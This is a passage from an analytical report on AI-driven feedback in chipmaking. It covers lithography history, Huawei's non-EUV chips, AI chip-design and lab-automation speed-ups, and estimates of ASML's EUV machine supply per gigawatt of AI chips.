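Chinese AI chips made without EUV can be compared with chips made with EUV in the same period. Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two dies made on a 7 nm process with immersion machines and multiple patterning. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the dies, although many of the earlier ones came through an intermediary from TSMC, which also made them without EUV.

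Each die reaches about 0.4 petaflops at 16-bit precision, slightly more than the A100's 0.3 but well below the H100's 1.0. Huawei compensates by using more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 of them and reaches about 300 petaflops, compared with 180 for an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell processors. The Huawei system uses almost four times as much electricity, so it does less than half as much calculation per watt.

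Making that many chips is difficult. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's AI chips at about 40 per cent, up from 20 per cent a year earlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official responsible for export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Nvidia was selling millions. Using more chips can thus make up for less advanced technology in a single large system, but low yields make this much harder across a whole country.

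Huawei's plans suggest that it may remain years behind Nvidia, with the gap roughly constant. In September 2025 it announced a chip for early 2026 with an 8-bit speed of 1 petaflop and another for late 2028 with 4 petaflops, an increase of about 1.7-fold a year. Nvidia's 8-bit speed grew at nearly the same rate from the H100 to Rubin. But Huawei's figures are targets, and part of the increase may come from using more silicon in each chip.

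The comparison also probably overstates the importance of EUV. Export controls also restrict China's access to advanced memory and to etching and inspection machines, so EUV is only one of the things Huawei's suppliers lack.

### Predicted limits that kept receding

Engineers have often been wrong about when an old technology would stop improving. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, Henderson (1994) investigated why optical lithography had lasted much longer than experts expected. Henderson collected the research costs and sales of every project to develop a lithography machine between 1962 and 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry. Participants then checked the written histories for errors.

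In the late 1970s, experts expected optical lithography to stop at features of about 1.4 micrometres. Their calculation used the formula for line width and a second one for depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp:

depth of focus = k₂ · λ / NA²

Chipmakers then wanted a depth of focus three times the line width. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0.5, this requires an NA of at most 0.5/3, or about 0.167. The shortest wavelength that seemed practical was 240 nm, which gives a narrowest line of 240/0.167, or about 1,440 nm.

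The old prediction used the right formulas, but the numbers in them changed. Chipmakers learned to control wafers well enough that a depth of focus equal to the line width was sufficient, which allowed a numerical aperture (NA) of 0.5 and lines of 480 nm. Lens makers, especially Nikon and Canon, learned to build the large lenses this required. Better resists and process control reduced k₁ from 1 to 0.8 in factories and 0.5 in research, which lowered the limit to about 240 nm. By 2007, immersion machines could print lines 40 times finer than the old prediction.

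Henderson concludes that experts had mistaken the current performance of lenses, resists and users for a physical limit. This supports Forethought's view that a new technology that arrives late need not hold everything else back. However, Henderson chose optical lithography because it had lasted unexpectedly long, so it is not a typical case. Some physical limits are also real, such as the leakage that Dennard and colleagues described in 1974, which did stop chip voltages from falling.

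### Late resists and better old machines

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) compared ten new generations of lithography machines that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. They measured how many years each generation took to outsell the dominant older one. They expected this to depend on how many problems the new machine's masks and resists had, and on how much the old machine could still improve.

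Adner and Kapoor measured the problems by counting articles about each generation's masks and resists in a trade journal. They measured the old machines' improvement by comparing the best old model on sale when the new generation arrived with the best one sold afterwards. They also interviewed 32 industry experts.

| New generation | Mask and resist problems | Improvement left in the old generation | Years to overtake it |
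|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity, projection, 436 nm, 193 nm immersion | Few | Little | 2, 2, 5 and 4 |
| 365 nm | Few | Much | 7 |
| 248 nm, 193 nm | Many | Much | 11 and 11 |
| 157 nm | Many | Much | Never |
| X-ray, electron beam | Many | Little | Never |

The 248 nm generation shows both effects. The machines went on sale in 1988, but the old resists absorbed too little of the new light, and most chipmakers had to wait for chemically amplified resists. The number of conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales of the machines rose rapidly as that number fell. Meanwhile, a new kind of mask let the older 365 nm machines print 350 nm features instead of 500 nm ones.

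When one component is late, the industry can move its research to another, as it did in the next delay. In its official 1991 roadmap, the industry expected 193 nm machines in 1996 and assumed that 248 nm machines could not print features below 250 nm. When resists for 193 nm ran late, companies moved research money back to 248 nm. Later roadmaps lowered the expected limit for 248 nm machines to 150 nm and then 130 nm, and the machines reached 130 nm in 2001. Adner and Kapoor call this a "last resort". They also found that research on the late technology sometimes helped the old one. For example, work on calcium fluoride for 157 nm lenses led to better 193 nm lenses.

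Their evidence has some weaknesses. It covers only ten cases, and the researchers already knew the outcomes when they sorted the cases into categories. Also, the later a new machine is, the more reason companies have to keep improving the old one, so a long delay may cause some of the improvement that is supposed to explain the delay.

*Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography*, an article by the same two researchers in Solid State Technology, concludes that the "weakest link" sets the pace of the whole system. This is compatible with their finding that chipmakers kept up with Moore's law despite many late machines. A lithography system needs all its parts, so a 248 nm machine is of little use without a resist. But a chipmaker can print the same pattern with a different complete system. A late part therefore matters less when another complete system is good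 enough.

### Who works on the bottleneck

Workarounds are more likely if companies have a reason to look for them. *Allocation of inventive effort in complex product systems* (Ethiraj, 2007) tested this idea on personal computers. It used product reviews in technical journals to identify which components were holding back computers in each period from 1981 to 1998, then tried to predict where companies would direct their research next.

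The results strongly supported three hypotheses: bottlenecks attracted research; companies whose own components were ahead had a strong incentive to work on the one that was behind; and this incentive grew with how much they had already invested in their components, presumably because customers would not pay for a faster part that the rest of the computer could not use.

*Value creation in innovation ecosystems* (Adner and Kapoor, 2010) found that, in lithography, problems with complementary products reduce the advantage of being first with a new machine. A company that is ahead therefore loses money when others are late, which gives it an incentive to help them. Intel, TSMC and Samsung acted on this incentive in 2012, when they paid for part of ASML's research.

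However, Ethiraj studied where companies directed their efforts, not how soon those efforts succeeded. Computer makers could often relieve a bottleneck with the next model of a component, whereas EUV remained late for years after chipmakers began paying for it. An AI developer could probably move its automated researchers to a bottleneck within days, but they might still have to wait for mirrors and test wafers.

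### X-rays and free-electron lasers

Companies are also developing rivals to ASML's machines. The American start-up Substrate wants to print chips with X-rays from a particle accelerator and compete with TSMC in making chips. Its chief executive, James Proud, discussed the plan in an October 2025 interview, which Thompson lists in *ASML*. That month the company showed images of patterns with features of about 12 nm, but no working chips. It aimed to start production in 2028.

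Drawing fine patterns has never been the main obstacle for rivals to optical lithography. Pease recalls that researchers used electron beams to draw lines less than 100 nm wide in 1960 and made a 10 nm feature three years later. But electron beams draw a pattern piece by piece, which made them too slow for mass production. X-ray lithography needed a mask the same size as the finished pattern, and the mask materials that worked with X-rays were not rigid enough. IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, according to Henderson. Pease concludes that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it.

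Another American company, xLight, wants to replace only the light source of an EUV machine. Its free-electron laser would send fast electrons past magnets with alternating poles, which make the electrons swerve from side to side and give off light. One laser could supply several machines. In December 2025 the US government agreed to provide xLight with up to $150 million, and the company aimed to have a prototype in 2028. Physicists have built free-electron lasers for research, but xLight has yet to show that one can run reliably enough for a factory.

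By Adner and Kapoor's reasoning, xLight has an easier task than Substrate, because it could use ASML's existing mirrors, masks and resists, while Substrate has to make a whole new system work. But xLight's benefit would be smaller, because a stronger light source mainly raises output, whereas Substrate's X-ray system, if it works, could print finer patterns.

### When a workaround keeps up the pace

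Immersion lithography kept chip progress on pace because it improved on the technology it replaced and reused most of the existing equipment. Multiple patterning also produced finer lines, but each further split of the pattern added steps, which raised costs and made yields harder to maintain. Huawei's use of more chips only partly makes up for a late technology, because every additional chip needs silicon and electricity.

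Leading chipmakers now use several workarounds at once. *The pace of progress, 4 years later* reports that an industry roadmap has delayed 8 nm lines from 2028 to 2033, partly because chipmakers have found other ways to fit more onto a chip. For example, putting the power wires on the back leaves more room for circuits on the front, without finer printing. But these methods help some parts of a chip less than others. The small memory cells that processors use for fast storage were the same size in a version of TSMC's 3 nm process as at 5 nm, and the next generation makes them less than 20 per cent denser. AI chips need a lot of this memory, so denser logic circuits alone will help them less and less.

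The time it takes to develop a workaround also matters. Immersion took about five years to go from a concept to a machine with an NA of 1.35, which was fast enough when a new node came every two or three years. If AI doubled the quality of chips every six months, five years would cover ten doublings, so AI would have to speed up the development of workarounds too.

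## How far automation can shorten the lags

Immersion lithography took about five years to develop. Whether AI could have done it in one depends on how engineers spent those years. A lag can contain five kinds of time:

- thinking, which includes having ideas, planning experiments and interpreting results
- computing, such as running simulations
- experiments, in which engineers make samples or test wafers and measure them
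- waiting for machines, deliveries or other people
- approval by managers, customers or regulators

If thinking takes up 60 per cent of a ten-year lag and AI makes it instant, four years remain, by Amdahl's law. Better thinking might shorten those four years too. Suppose they consist of half a year of computing, two years of experiments, one year of waiting and half a year of approvals. If better planning by an AI system halves the number of experiments engineers need, and the computing and waiting also fall by half, the total drops to 2.25 years.

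The 60 per cent is only an example. Davidson and colleagues used the same figure for thinking's share of research inputs, which may be very different from its share of research time. A company can spend most of its research budget on salaries while its engineers spend most of a project waiting for test wafers.

The time that experiments take depends on three numbers:

time = N · t / P

Here N is the number of experiments a project needs, t is how long each one takes, and P is how many the company runs at once. AI can reduce N by choosing experiments better, and robots or faster instruments can reduce t. The company can usually raise P by spending more, but this doesn't help if each result determines what to try next, because the experiments then have to run one at a time.

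### Chip design

Chip design is mostly thinking and computing, so AI should be able to speed it up more than the other stages. *Defying Moore* gives a typical timeline of about 18 months. Engineers first write register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves through the circuit in each clock cycle. They verify that the code does what they intended, then use software to place the transistors and wires. After they send the layout to the fab (the "tape-out"), they wait for the first chips and test them. Large products can take longer. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and two universities, write in *Academia x Industry* that a production chip can take multiple years.

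Computers could design simple processors before the current AI agents existed. *QiMeng* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that designed the logic of a 32-bit processor within five hours. The program starts with a random circuit, tests it in a simulator, and replaces the parts that give wrong answers with more detailed ones, so accuracy rises with every round. The researchers sent the design for manufacture in 2021, and the chip was about as fast as Intel's 486 from the early 1990s. A successor is some 380 times faster and matches a common Arm processor of the 2010s. Neither design used a large language model. Engineers already knew exactly what these processors should do, an advantage that a new AI chip would lack.

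By 2026, AI agents were working on commercial chips. In June, Cadence (2026), which sells chip design software, announced a "virtual engineer" that writes RTL, plans tests, runs simulations and fixes the faults it finds. Cadence expects it to cut a typical five-week verification loop at Nvidia to less than a day, a speed-up of more than 40 times. Cadence's main competitor, Synopsys (2026), presented autonomous agents for long design tasks in July. *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI* (Downing, 2026) reports that Synopsys plans to make a platform with seven specialised agents generally available by the end of the year.

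Start-ups advertise even larger time savings. *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news report, says that an AI system from Architect Labs went from a specification to a working prototype of an AI chip in two weeks, with no engineers involved in design, verification or programming. Since a fab needs about three months to make a chip, the prototype was presumably a simulation or a reprogrammable chip. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes another AI-designed processor, Frostbite. In tests before manufacturing, it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple processor core, or 3.83 times on the 15 programs that AI had not tuned. Better processors than that simple core already exist, so this does not show that the agents can beat the best human designers.

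The most relevant case for AI progress is Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom to run AI models. According to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese investors' commentary, the chip reached tape-out in about nine months, and AI is cutting design cycles from 18 to 24 months to less than a year. If so, AI developers have already halved the design part of the lag in their own feedback loop. But the nine months don't include manufacturing, and Broadcom's experience with similar chips may explain some of the speed.

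### What faster design leaves

Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies Amdahl's law to a chip project. If writing the design takes a fifth of the time and AI does it 20 times as fast, the whole project is only 1.235 times as fast. The result depends heavily on the assumed share. Zhang and colleagues cite Nvidia as saying that writing hardware code takes more than 70 per cent of the development cycle. At 70 per cent, the same AI would make the project about three times as fast. Nvidia's figure probably includes work that Wang counts as verification.

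Verification is hard because a design can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose an AI agent adds a small buffer to a chip to shorten a slow signal path. If the next part of the chip stops accepting data, the buffer may overflow and lose data. A test in which the next part is always ready would not reveal this fault. If one agent wrote both the design and the test, it may have made the same mistake in both. Lee and colleagues report many cases in which AI produced the design and its tests together, although the long-standing practice is to keep the two separate.

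Engineers can save more time by avoiding repeated checks than by writing the design faster. In Wang's hypothetical example, writing the design takes 20 units, coordination 10 and verification 70. Writing 20 times faster cuts the total from 100 to 81. If engineers can also show that three-quarters of their earlier checks still hold after a change, the total falls to 32.5, including 4 units for keeping track of the checks. A small change can still force them to redo almost everything, for example if it moves wires all over the chip.

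AI also has less to learn from in chip design than in software. Zhang and colleagues cite a count that found 42 times as many public examples of Python as of Verilog, a common hardware language. Much other knowledge exists only in engineers' heads, such as why a team once made an exception to a timing rule. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026) lists failure on new process nodes among AI's main weaknesses in the physical layout of chips. AI has improved greatly since the workshop took place in December 2024, but the first designers to use a new node will always have few earlier designs for an AI to learn from.

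A chip design can still need a lot of work after AI has written the code. In a student contest described in *From Prompts to Silicon* (Mirfasihi, Dharavath and colleagues, 2026), 108 teams used language models to extend a small processor. More than two-thirds of the students had never used Verilog, and only 22 teams completed all four stages, which took about four months. Two winning designs passed every physical check for an old 130 nm process and went to a fab. The contest had no teams working without AI for comparison, and students may drop out for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence of what professionals could do.

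Wang also estimates the time saved across a whole project, ending with a chip that has passed its tests. The shares and speed-ups are assumptions about the next three to five years, not measurements.

| Part of the project | Share of time | Speed-up, central case | Speed-up, optimistic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and writing code | 15% | 4× | 8× |
| Verification and debugging | 35% | 2× | 4× |
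| Integration and physical checks | 20% | 1.25× | 1.75× |
| Fabrication, assembly and production tests | 20% | 1.03× | 1.1× |
| Testing whether the new chip works | 10% | 1.2× | 1.5× |
| Whole project, with 3% added for record keeping | | 1.47× | 2× |

An 18-month project would then take about 12 months in the central case and 9 in the optimistic one. Even the optimistic case's speed-up may be too low for verification, if Cadence can deliver close to a 40-fold speed-up. If AI instead made the first three parts instant and left the other two unchanged, the project would take 5.4 months, including 3.6 for fabrication and assembly. Those 3.6 months are about 16 weeks, in line with the 14 to 20 weeks that the Semiconductor Industry Association gave for making wafers on advanced processes in 2021.

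After that, mistakes become the main cause of delay. In a 2024 industry survey that Wang cites, only 14 per cent of projects had a chip that worked the first time, and 75 per cent finished late. Making and testing a chip takes 5.4 months, so a fault that forces the company to do both again raises the total to almost 11. An AI system that prevented the repeat by spending an extra month on verification would save more than four months.

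The company then has to mass-produce the chip. Forethought estimates that making as many new chips as already exist would take about a year, based on Nvidia's sales of AI chips, which have doubled about every 12 months. A developer could train a new model sooner by devoting a larger share of the new chips to it. Faster design does not shorten that production time, though better chips would make each month of production more valuable.

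### Learning cycles in process development

Fabrication time matters more in process development because engineers repeat fabrication many times. Suppose a new node needs 20 consecutive learning cycles, each with 16 weeks in the fab and 4 weeks of measurement and thinking. The cycles would take 400 weeks, or 7.7 years, which is within the six to ten years estimated earlier for process development. The table shows how AI could reduce this time.

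| Change | Number of cycles | Weeks per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 7.7 years |
| Measurement and thinking become instant | 20 | 16 | 6.2 years |
| Engineers also need half as many cycles | 10 | 16 | 3.1 years |
| Wafers also spend half as long in the fab | 10 | 8 | 1.5 years |

In real projects, engineers start new wafers before the previous ones are finished, and they test many changes on wafers that go through only a few steps. But the example still shows why instant thinking would help mainly by reducing the number of cycles.

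The 16 weeks are not a physical minimum, because wafers spend much of that time in queues. If a recipe has 2,000 steps, 16 weeks allow an average of 80 minutes for each, including waiting and transport. For a simple queue, the total time is

time in the fab = t / (1 − u)

where t is the time without any waiting and u is the fraction of the time that the machines are busy. If t is four weeks and the machines are busy 75 per cent of the time, a wafer takes 16 weeks. At 50 per cent, it takes eight. The fab then makes a third fewer wafers, so speed is expensive. Real fabs are more complicated than this formula, but they face the same trade-off, and chipmakers already let urgent wafers jump the queue. A company that valued fast research enough could therefore shorten its learning cycles without any help from AI.

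Simulation could in principle replace many test wafers. Engineers already simulate how light passes through a mask, how a plasma etches a hole and how current flows in a transistor. But a simulation is only as accurate as its model, and the model needs data from real wafers. This is a serious problem for a new process, where the important effects may be unknown. Intel's engineers used simulations to explain why their first transistors with hafnium oxide were slow, but only after making them and seeing the fault. Manufacturing steps also affect each other. A film that looks perfect after deposition may change when a later step heats it.

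In 2023 Keren Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research published an early test in Nature of how far algorithms can reduce the number of experiments. They built a computer game in which players had to find a recipe, or set of machine settings, for etching a deep, narrow hole. Each recipe a player tried cost an imaginary $1,000, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000. The best human expert reached the target for $105,000. The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of the results so far and picks the most promising settings to try next. On their own, they rarely beat the expert, because they wasted money on poor settings at the start, but they were better at the final adjustments. When the expert began the search and an algorithm finished it, the cost fell to $52,000.

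Halving the cost of experiments is a useful gain, and today's AI might do better. The 2023 algorithms had no prior information about plasma physics, whereas a modern language model has been trained on a great deal of text about it and could perhaps take the expert's place at the start. However, the game covered only one step of a process that can have 2,000, and the wafers were simulated, so the results could not include any effect missing from the simulation. The game also measured cost rather than time, and trying one recipe at a time may be cheaper than testing ten at once but take longer.

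AI has since had larger effects on chipmakers' calculations than on wafer processing. Wang cites a report from Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys that they had made some mask-design calculations 40 to 60 times faster. That shortens the wait for a mask, but not the weeks a wafer then spends in the fab. A McKinsey analysis from August 2026 linked AI in the fab to quicker reviews of process changes, but to only 3 to 5 per cent more output from some machines. The quicker reviews matter more here because they shorten the time for approval.

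### Laboratories that run themselves

In a self-driving laboratory, an algorithm chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the algorithm uses the result to choose the next one. This can speed up research by reducing the number of experiments needed or by making each one faster. In 2025 Adedire Adesiji and colleagues reviewed published comparisons and found that the algorithms typically needed about a sixth as many experiments as simpler methods, such as choosing at random. A skilled scientist would also do better than chance, so the advantage over human researchers is probably smaller.

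In the same year, a group at North Carolina State University reported a faster way to run experiments on making quantum dots, tiny crystals that give off light. Earlier systems mixed the ingredients, waited for the reaction to settle and then measured the result. The new system changed the mixture continuously and measured it every half-second as it flowed past, which produced at least ten times as much data. This works for liquids that react quickly in a thin tube, but it would be much harder with a film that has to go through a sequence of separate machines.

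Two projects from 2023 became famous for finding new materials, and both led to disputes. Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and rated about 380,000 of them as stable. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined some of them and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used robots to mix and heat powders, and reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

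A group that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. In many cases the predicted structure had two kinds of metal atom in separate, regular positions, but in the real material they were probably mixed at random, which made it a known compound. The robots did experiments very quickly, but the software analysed the results incorrectly. A laboratory can therefore produce many results a day without learning much, if it can't tell which of them are correct. The criticism concerns the systems of 2023 and does not show that later ones make the same mistakes.

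Even a perfect version of GNoME or the A-Lab would have helped little with hafnium oxide, because chemists already knew the compound. A self-driving laboratory could have helped more with the oxide films, which trapped charge, a problem Intel spent about two years on. If the laboratory had solved it with a sixth of the experiments, those two years might have shrunk to four months, and the whole project from 11 years to a little over nine. The rest of the work involved complete transistors, for which Intel needed a fab.

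### Deposition and ageing

Some experiments have a minimum duration that better planning by AI can't shorten. Each cycle of atomic layer deposition adds roughly a tenth of a nanometre, so a 3-nanometre film needs about 30 cycles. At ten seconds a cycle, that takes five minutes. Single steps like this are short compared with the weeks a wafer spends in the fab. Deposition therefore limits research mainly when a recipe has very many steps or when the machine is busy with other wafers.

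Ageing is harder to speed up. A chip should work for years, and its makers can't wait years to find out whether it does. They heat it instead, because many faults develop faster at high temperatures. The speed-up is

exp[(E/k_B) · (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where E is the energy needed to start the process that causes the fault, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and the temperatures are in kelvins. A typical value for E is 0.7 electronvolts. Testing at 125 °C a chip that will normally run at 55 °C then speeds up ageing 78 times. A common test lasts 1,000 hours, or six weeks, which corresponds to almost nine years of use.

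Engineers can't simply heat the chip further, because very high temperatures cause faults that would never occur in normal use. They also need to know E, which for a new material they have to measure by testing at several temperatures. These tests can run in parallel, so a company with enough equipment could finish them all in only slightly more time than the slowest test takes. AI might learn to predict late failures from small changes in the first few days. But it would need examples of failed chips, and there are none at first for a new material.

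A six-week ageing test is a small part of a ten-year lag. It matters more if a chip fails, because engineers must then change the process, make new wafers and restart the test. It would also matter more if AI had removed most other delays. For example, if a learning cycle took eight weeks without the test, adding the test would lengthen it to 14 weeks, so engineers would probably run full tests only on their most promising versions.

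Chipmakers could also save time on the tests that screen chips for defects in production. According to Wang, researchers at the chipmaker NXP studied products that go through 41 to 164 tests each, and proposed dropping 42 to 74 per cent of the tests for some of these products. The share of testing time saved may be smaller, since some tests take much longer than others. Dropping a test may also let a rare defect through, or remove data that engineers use to improve the manufacturing process.

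### Design, masks, fabrication and testing in one place

Companies could also shorten the lags by reorganising the work. Terafab, a chip factory that Elon Musk plans to build, would bring design, mask making, fabrication and testing together. Engineers could then test a chip, change the design, make a new mask and try again without waiting for another company.

How much time this would save depends on how busy the fab keeps its machines. Suppose AI has made design instant, and one round takes three weeks for masks, 16 for fabrication, three for packaging and testing, and two for shipping between sites. Putting everything in one place would eliminate the shipping and reduce the total from 24 weeks to 22. If the factory also left its machines idle half the time, fabrication would take eight weeks and the total would fall to 14. Most of the saving would come from spare capacity, which a company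 could also buy in an ordinary fab. But a factory meant to produce huge numbers of chips has an incentive to keep its machines busy.

Engineers can revise a chip faster when only the wiring needs to change. They hold some wafers back after the transistors are finished, then run only the later steps with new masks. This works well for correcting a mistake in a chip but not for developing a new transistor, which requires starting from bare silicon.

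Intel is a partial test of the idea, because it has long designed, manufactured and tested its own processors. Its 10 nm process was still delayed by three years because it did not work well enough. Close collaboration can still help, as Applied Materials hopes its research centre will show. A single owner could also set priorities that suppliers and customers would otherwise have to negotiate. But a new factory would have much the same time limits as an old one unless it processed wafers differently.

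### How much evidence the premise has

Forethought assumes that AI will shorten the long lags. The evidence for this is now fairly good in chip design, but it comes mostly from companies that sell the tools, and chip design has one of the shortest lags. In process development and materials research, the measured gains come from single steps or small laboratory experiments, so they can't simply be extrapolated to a whole project.

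Large reductions are still plausible. The reduction from 7.7 years to 1.5 in the example with 20 learning cycles would not require a new kind of machine, and a chipmaker can already buy shorter queues. It is uncertain whether AI could also halve the number of full cycles, because thousands of steps interact in each cycle and the most important problems may be new. I think it probably could, because much of what engineers do between cycles is the kind of reasoning at which AI is improving fastest, but this is a judgement about future AI rather than a measured result.

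Much shorter lags are more speculative. Forethought suggests that if factories could make chips in a day, chip technology might improve as fast as software. As evidence that very fast production is possible, it points out that fruit flies, whose brains process information, can double their numbers in days. The flies show that it is physically possible to grow a complicated information processor quickly, but not how to do so with silicon. Forethought also notes that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs as a chip can.

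Even a fivefold reduction in the lag, from ten years to two, would raise the growth rate from 0.17 to 0.43 a year in the simplest feedback loop with k = 1. But an AI developer would have to wait two years for this benefit, because the first project with the shorter lag would take that long.

Direct evidence will also take time. The clearest test would be for a chipmaker to bring a new node or material into production in half the usual six to ten years, with AI doing most of the research. At that pace, a project started in 2026, when agents could first do much of the work, would reach production between 2029 and 2031.

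## Building the machines and factories

Shortening the lag for a new process node would bring better chips sooner, but chipmakers would still need enough EUV machines to print them. People often confuse the claim that research on these machines is slow with the claim that ASML can't build enough of them. Slow research delays better chip technology, while a shortage of machines limits how many chips can be made.

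Designing better EUV machines and building enough of them are separate problems. Even if ASML never improved its machines again, the number of AI chips would still depend on how many of the current model it could build. An AI system that did all of ASML's research instantly would not remove this limit, because ASML would still have to assemble each machine from parts that take months to make.

### How many machines a gigawatt of chips needs

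AI companies usually state the size of their data centres in gigawatts of electricity. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated how many EUV machines each gigawatt requires. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips takes about 55,000 3 nm wafers, 6,000 5 nm wafers and 170,000 memory wafers. Each 3 nm wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, once for every layer that needs it, so the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes. Patel puts the total for all the wafers at about 2 million, so the others need roughly five passes each.

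A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 machines per gigawatt, which Patel rounds to 3.5. Chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Patel expected ASML to deliver about 70 more in 2026 and 80 in 2027, rising to 100 a year by 2030, which would bring the total to about 700. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, that is enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

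That limit is well above the roughly 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity that Patel estimated companies were adding in the United States in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts. But several other companies want similar amounts, and phones and ordinary computers also need chips made with EUV machines.

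By the same arithmetic, the machines that chipmakers already had could make enough chips each year for 70 to 85 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, several times what companies were adding in the United States. Most of the remaining output presumably went into phones, computers, ordinary memory and data centres elsewhere. Chipmakers could therefore make more AI chips for a while by making fewer other chips. Patel thinks they have already done most of the easy switching.

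The table changes one assumption at a time. It takes 275 as the number of machines at the start of 2026.

| Assumption | Machines by 2030 | AI chips per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 GW |
| Machines delivered during 2030 are not yet working | 600 | 170 GW |
| Half the machines make other kinds of chips | 700 | 100 GW |
| Each machine handles 150 wafers an hour | 700 | 400 GW |
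| ASML builds 65, 85 and then 110 machines a year, with no further growth | 755 | 215 GW |
| ASML's output keeps growing by 30 per cent a year until 2030 | 865 | 245 GW |

Patel acknowledges that AI will not get every machine. He also leaves out improvements in speed to keep the calculation simple, and that omission matters more than any plausible error in the number of machines. ASML's best machines can already process 220 wafers an hour in its own tests, almost three times Patel's figure, and its stronger light source should raise that further. Chipmakers probably get much less in practice, because they use larger doses of light for the finest patterns and many of their machines are older. Still, an average of 150 wafers an hour by 2030 would double the ceiling.

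### ASML's expansion plans

Patel's forecast of machine output soon looked too low. In July 2026, ASML (2026) said it could make about 65 standard EUV machines that year, planned to add 30 per cent for 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. Both increases together would bring output to about 110 machines in 2028, whereas Patel had expected only a little over 100 by the end of the decade. Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates* also gives the figure of 110, citing JPMorgan analysts who had met ASML's finance chief.

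But Patel was right about the shortage. In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand" of its customers, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. Fouquet said the company was looking for ways to raise capacity by more than the 30 per cent, especially from 2028.

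Faster expansion would still raise the total slowly, because most of the machines working in 2030 will have been built before any new plan takes effect. If ASML's output keeps growing by 30 per cent a year, the table shows it reaching 186 machines in 2030, almost twice Patel's figure, but the ceiling rises by less than a quarter. A shortage of new machines would not suddenly stop chip production either, since chipmakers would keep using the ones they have.

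Hsiao reports in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (2026) that ASML can make the first two increases without new cleanrooms. Later growth may depend on a second campus in Eindhoven, where construction began in September 2026. Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026) reports that the first phase will be finished in 2029. It will have room for at least 3,000 employees, most of whom will move from existing sites. The campus will therefore add little to the number of machines ASML makes before 2029, and perhaps not much after that until ASML hires and trains more people.

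Some commenters on Patel's interview doubted that demand would grow as he expects. One pointed out that data centres make electricity and consumer electronics more expensive, which could lead governments to restrict the centres. In that case AI companies might never need all the chips that the machines could make. ASML's orders are evidence against this, at least for the next few years, though customers can order too much during a boom.

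### Mirrors, stages and cautious suppliers

ASML assembles its machines from parts from thousands of other companies. Patel divides a machine into four main parts: Cymer's light source, optics that come mainly from Zeiss, and the two stages that move the mask and the wafer. ASML and its suppliers make these parts in California, Connecticut and Europe.

These parts are hard to make in larger numbers. According to Patel, ASML needs about a thousand EUV mirrors a year, too few for ordinary mass production, so highly specialised workers finish and check them more or less individually. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people on this work. The two stages accelerate in opposite directions at several times the force of gravity. Successive chip layers must line up to within about 3 nanometres, so each moving part must stay accurate to less than one nanometre. Slightly worse parts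 from a new supplier could ruin every wafer.

Making more of one part does not help if another is still scarce. If Cymer doubled its output of light sources while Zeiss made only 10 per cent more mirrors, ASML could finish only 10 per cent more machines. After testing a finished machine, ASML takes it apart, flies it to the customer in many loads and reassembles it, which adds months.

Suppliers have also chosen to expand cautiously. The chip industry has been through many booms and busts, and a company that builds a factory just before demand falls can lose a lot of money. Patel describes how this caution builds up along the supply chain. AI companies ask for a certain number of chips, Nvidia plans for somewhat fewer, and each supplier further down plans for fewer still. If each of four companies in a chain plans for 10 per cent less than its customer asks for, the last will prepare to meet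 only 66 per cent of the original demand.

Money should not be the main obstacle, because EUV machines cost little compared with the data centres that depend on them. The 3.5 machines needed to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre cost about $1.2 billion, while the data centre costs about $50 billion. Doubling the price of the machines would add only about 2 per cent to the cost of the data centre, even if chipmakers used each machine for just one year. They use them for many years, so the true increase would be smaller. According to Patel, ASML has never raised its prices by more than it improved its machines, but Hsiao reports that the company now sees room to charge more. ASML could use some of the extra revenue to guarantee orders for its suppliers. This would remove part of their reason for caution, but mirror specialists would still take just as long to train.

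### The Samsung engineer's argument

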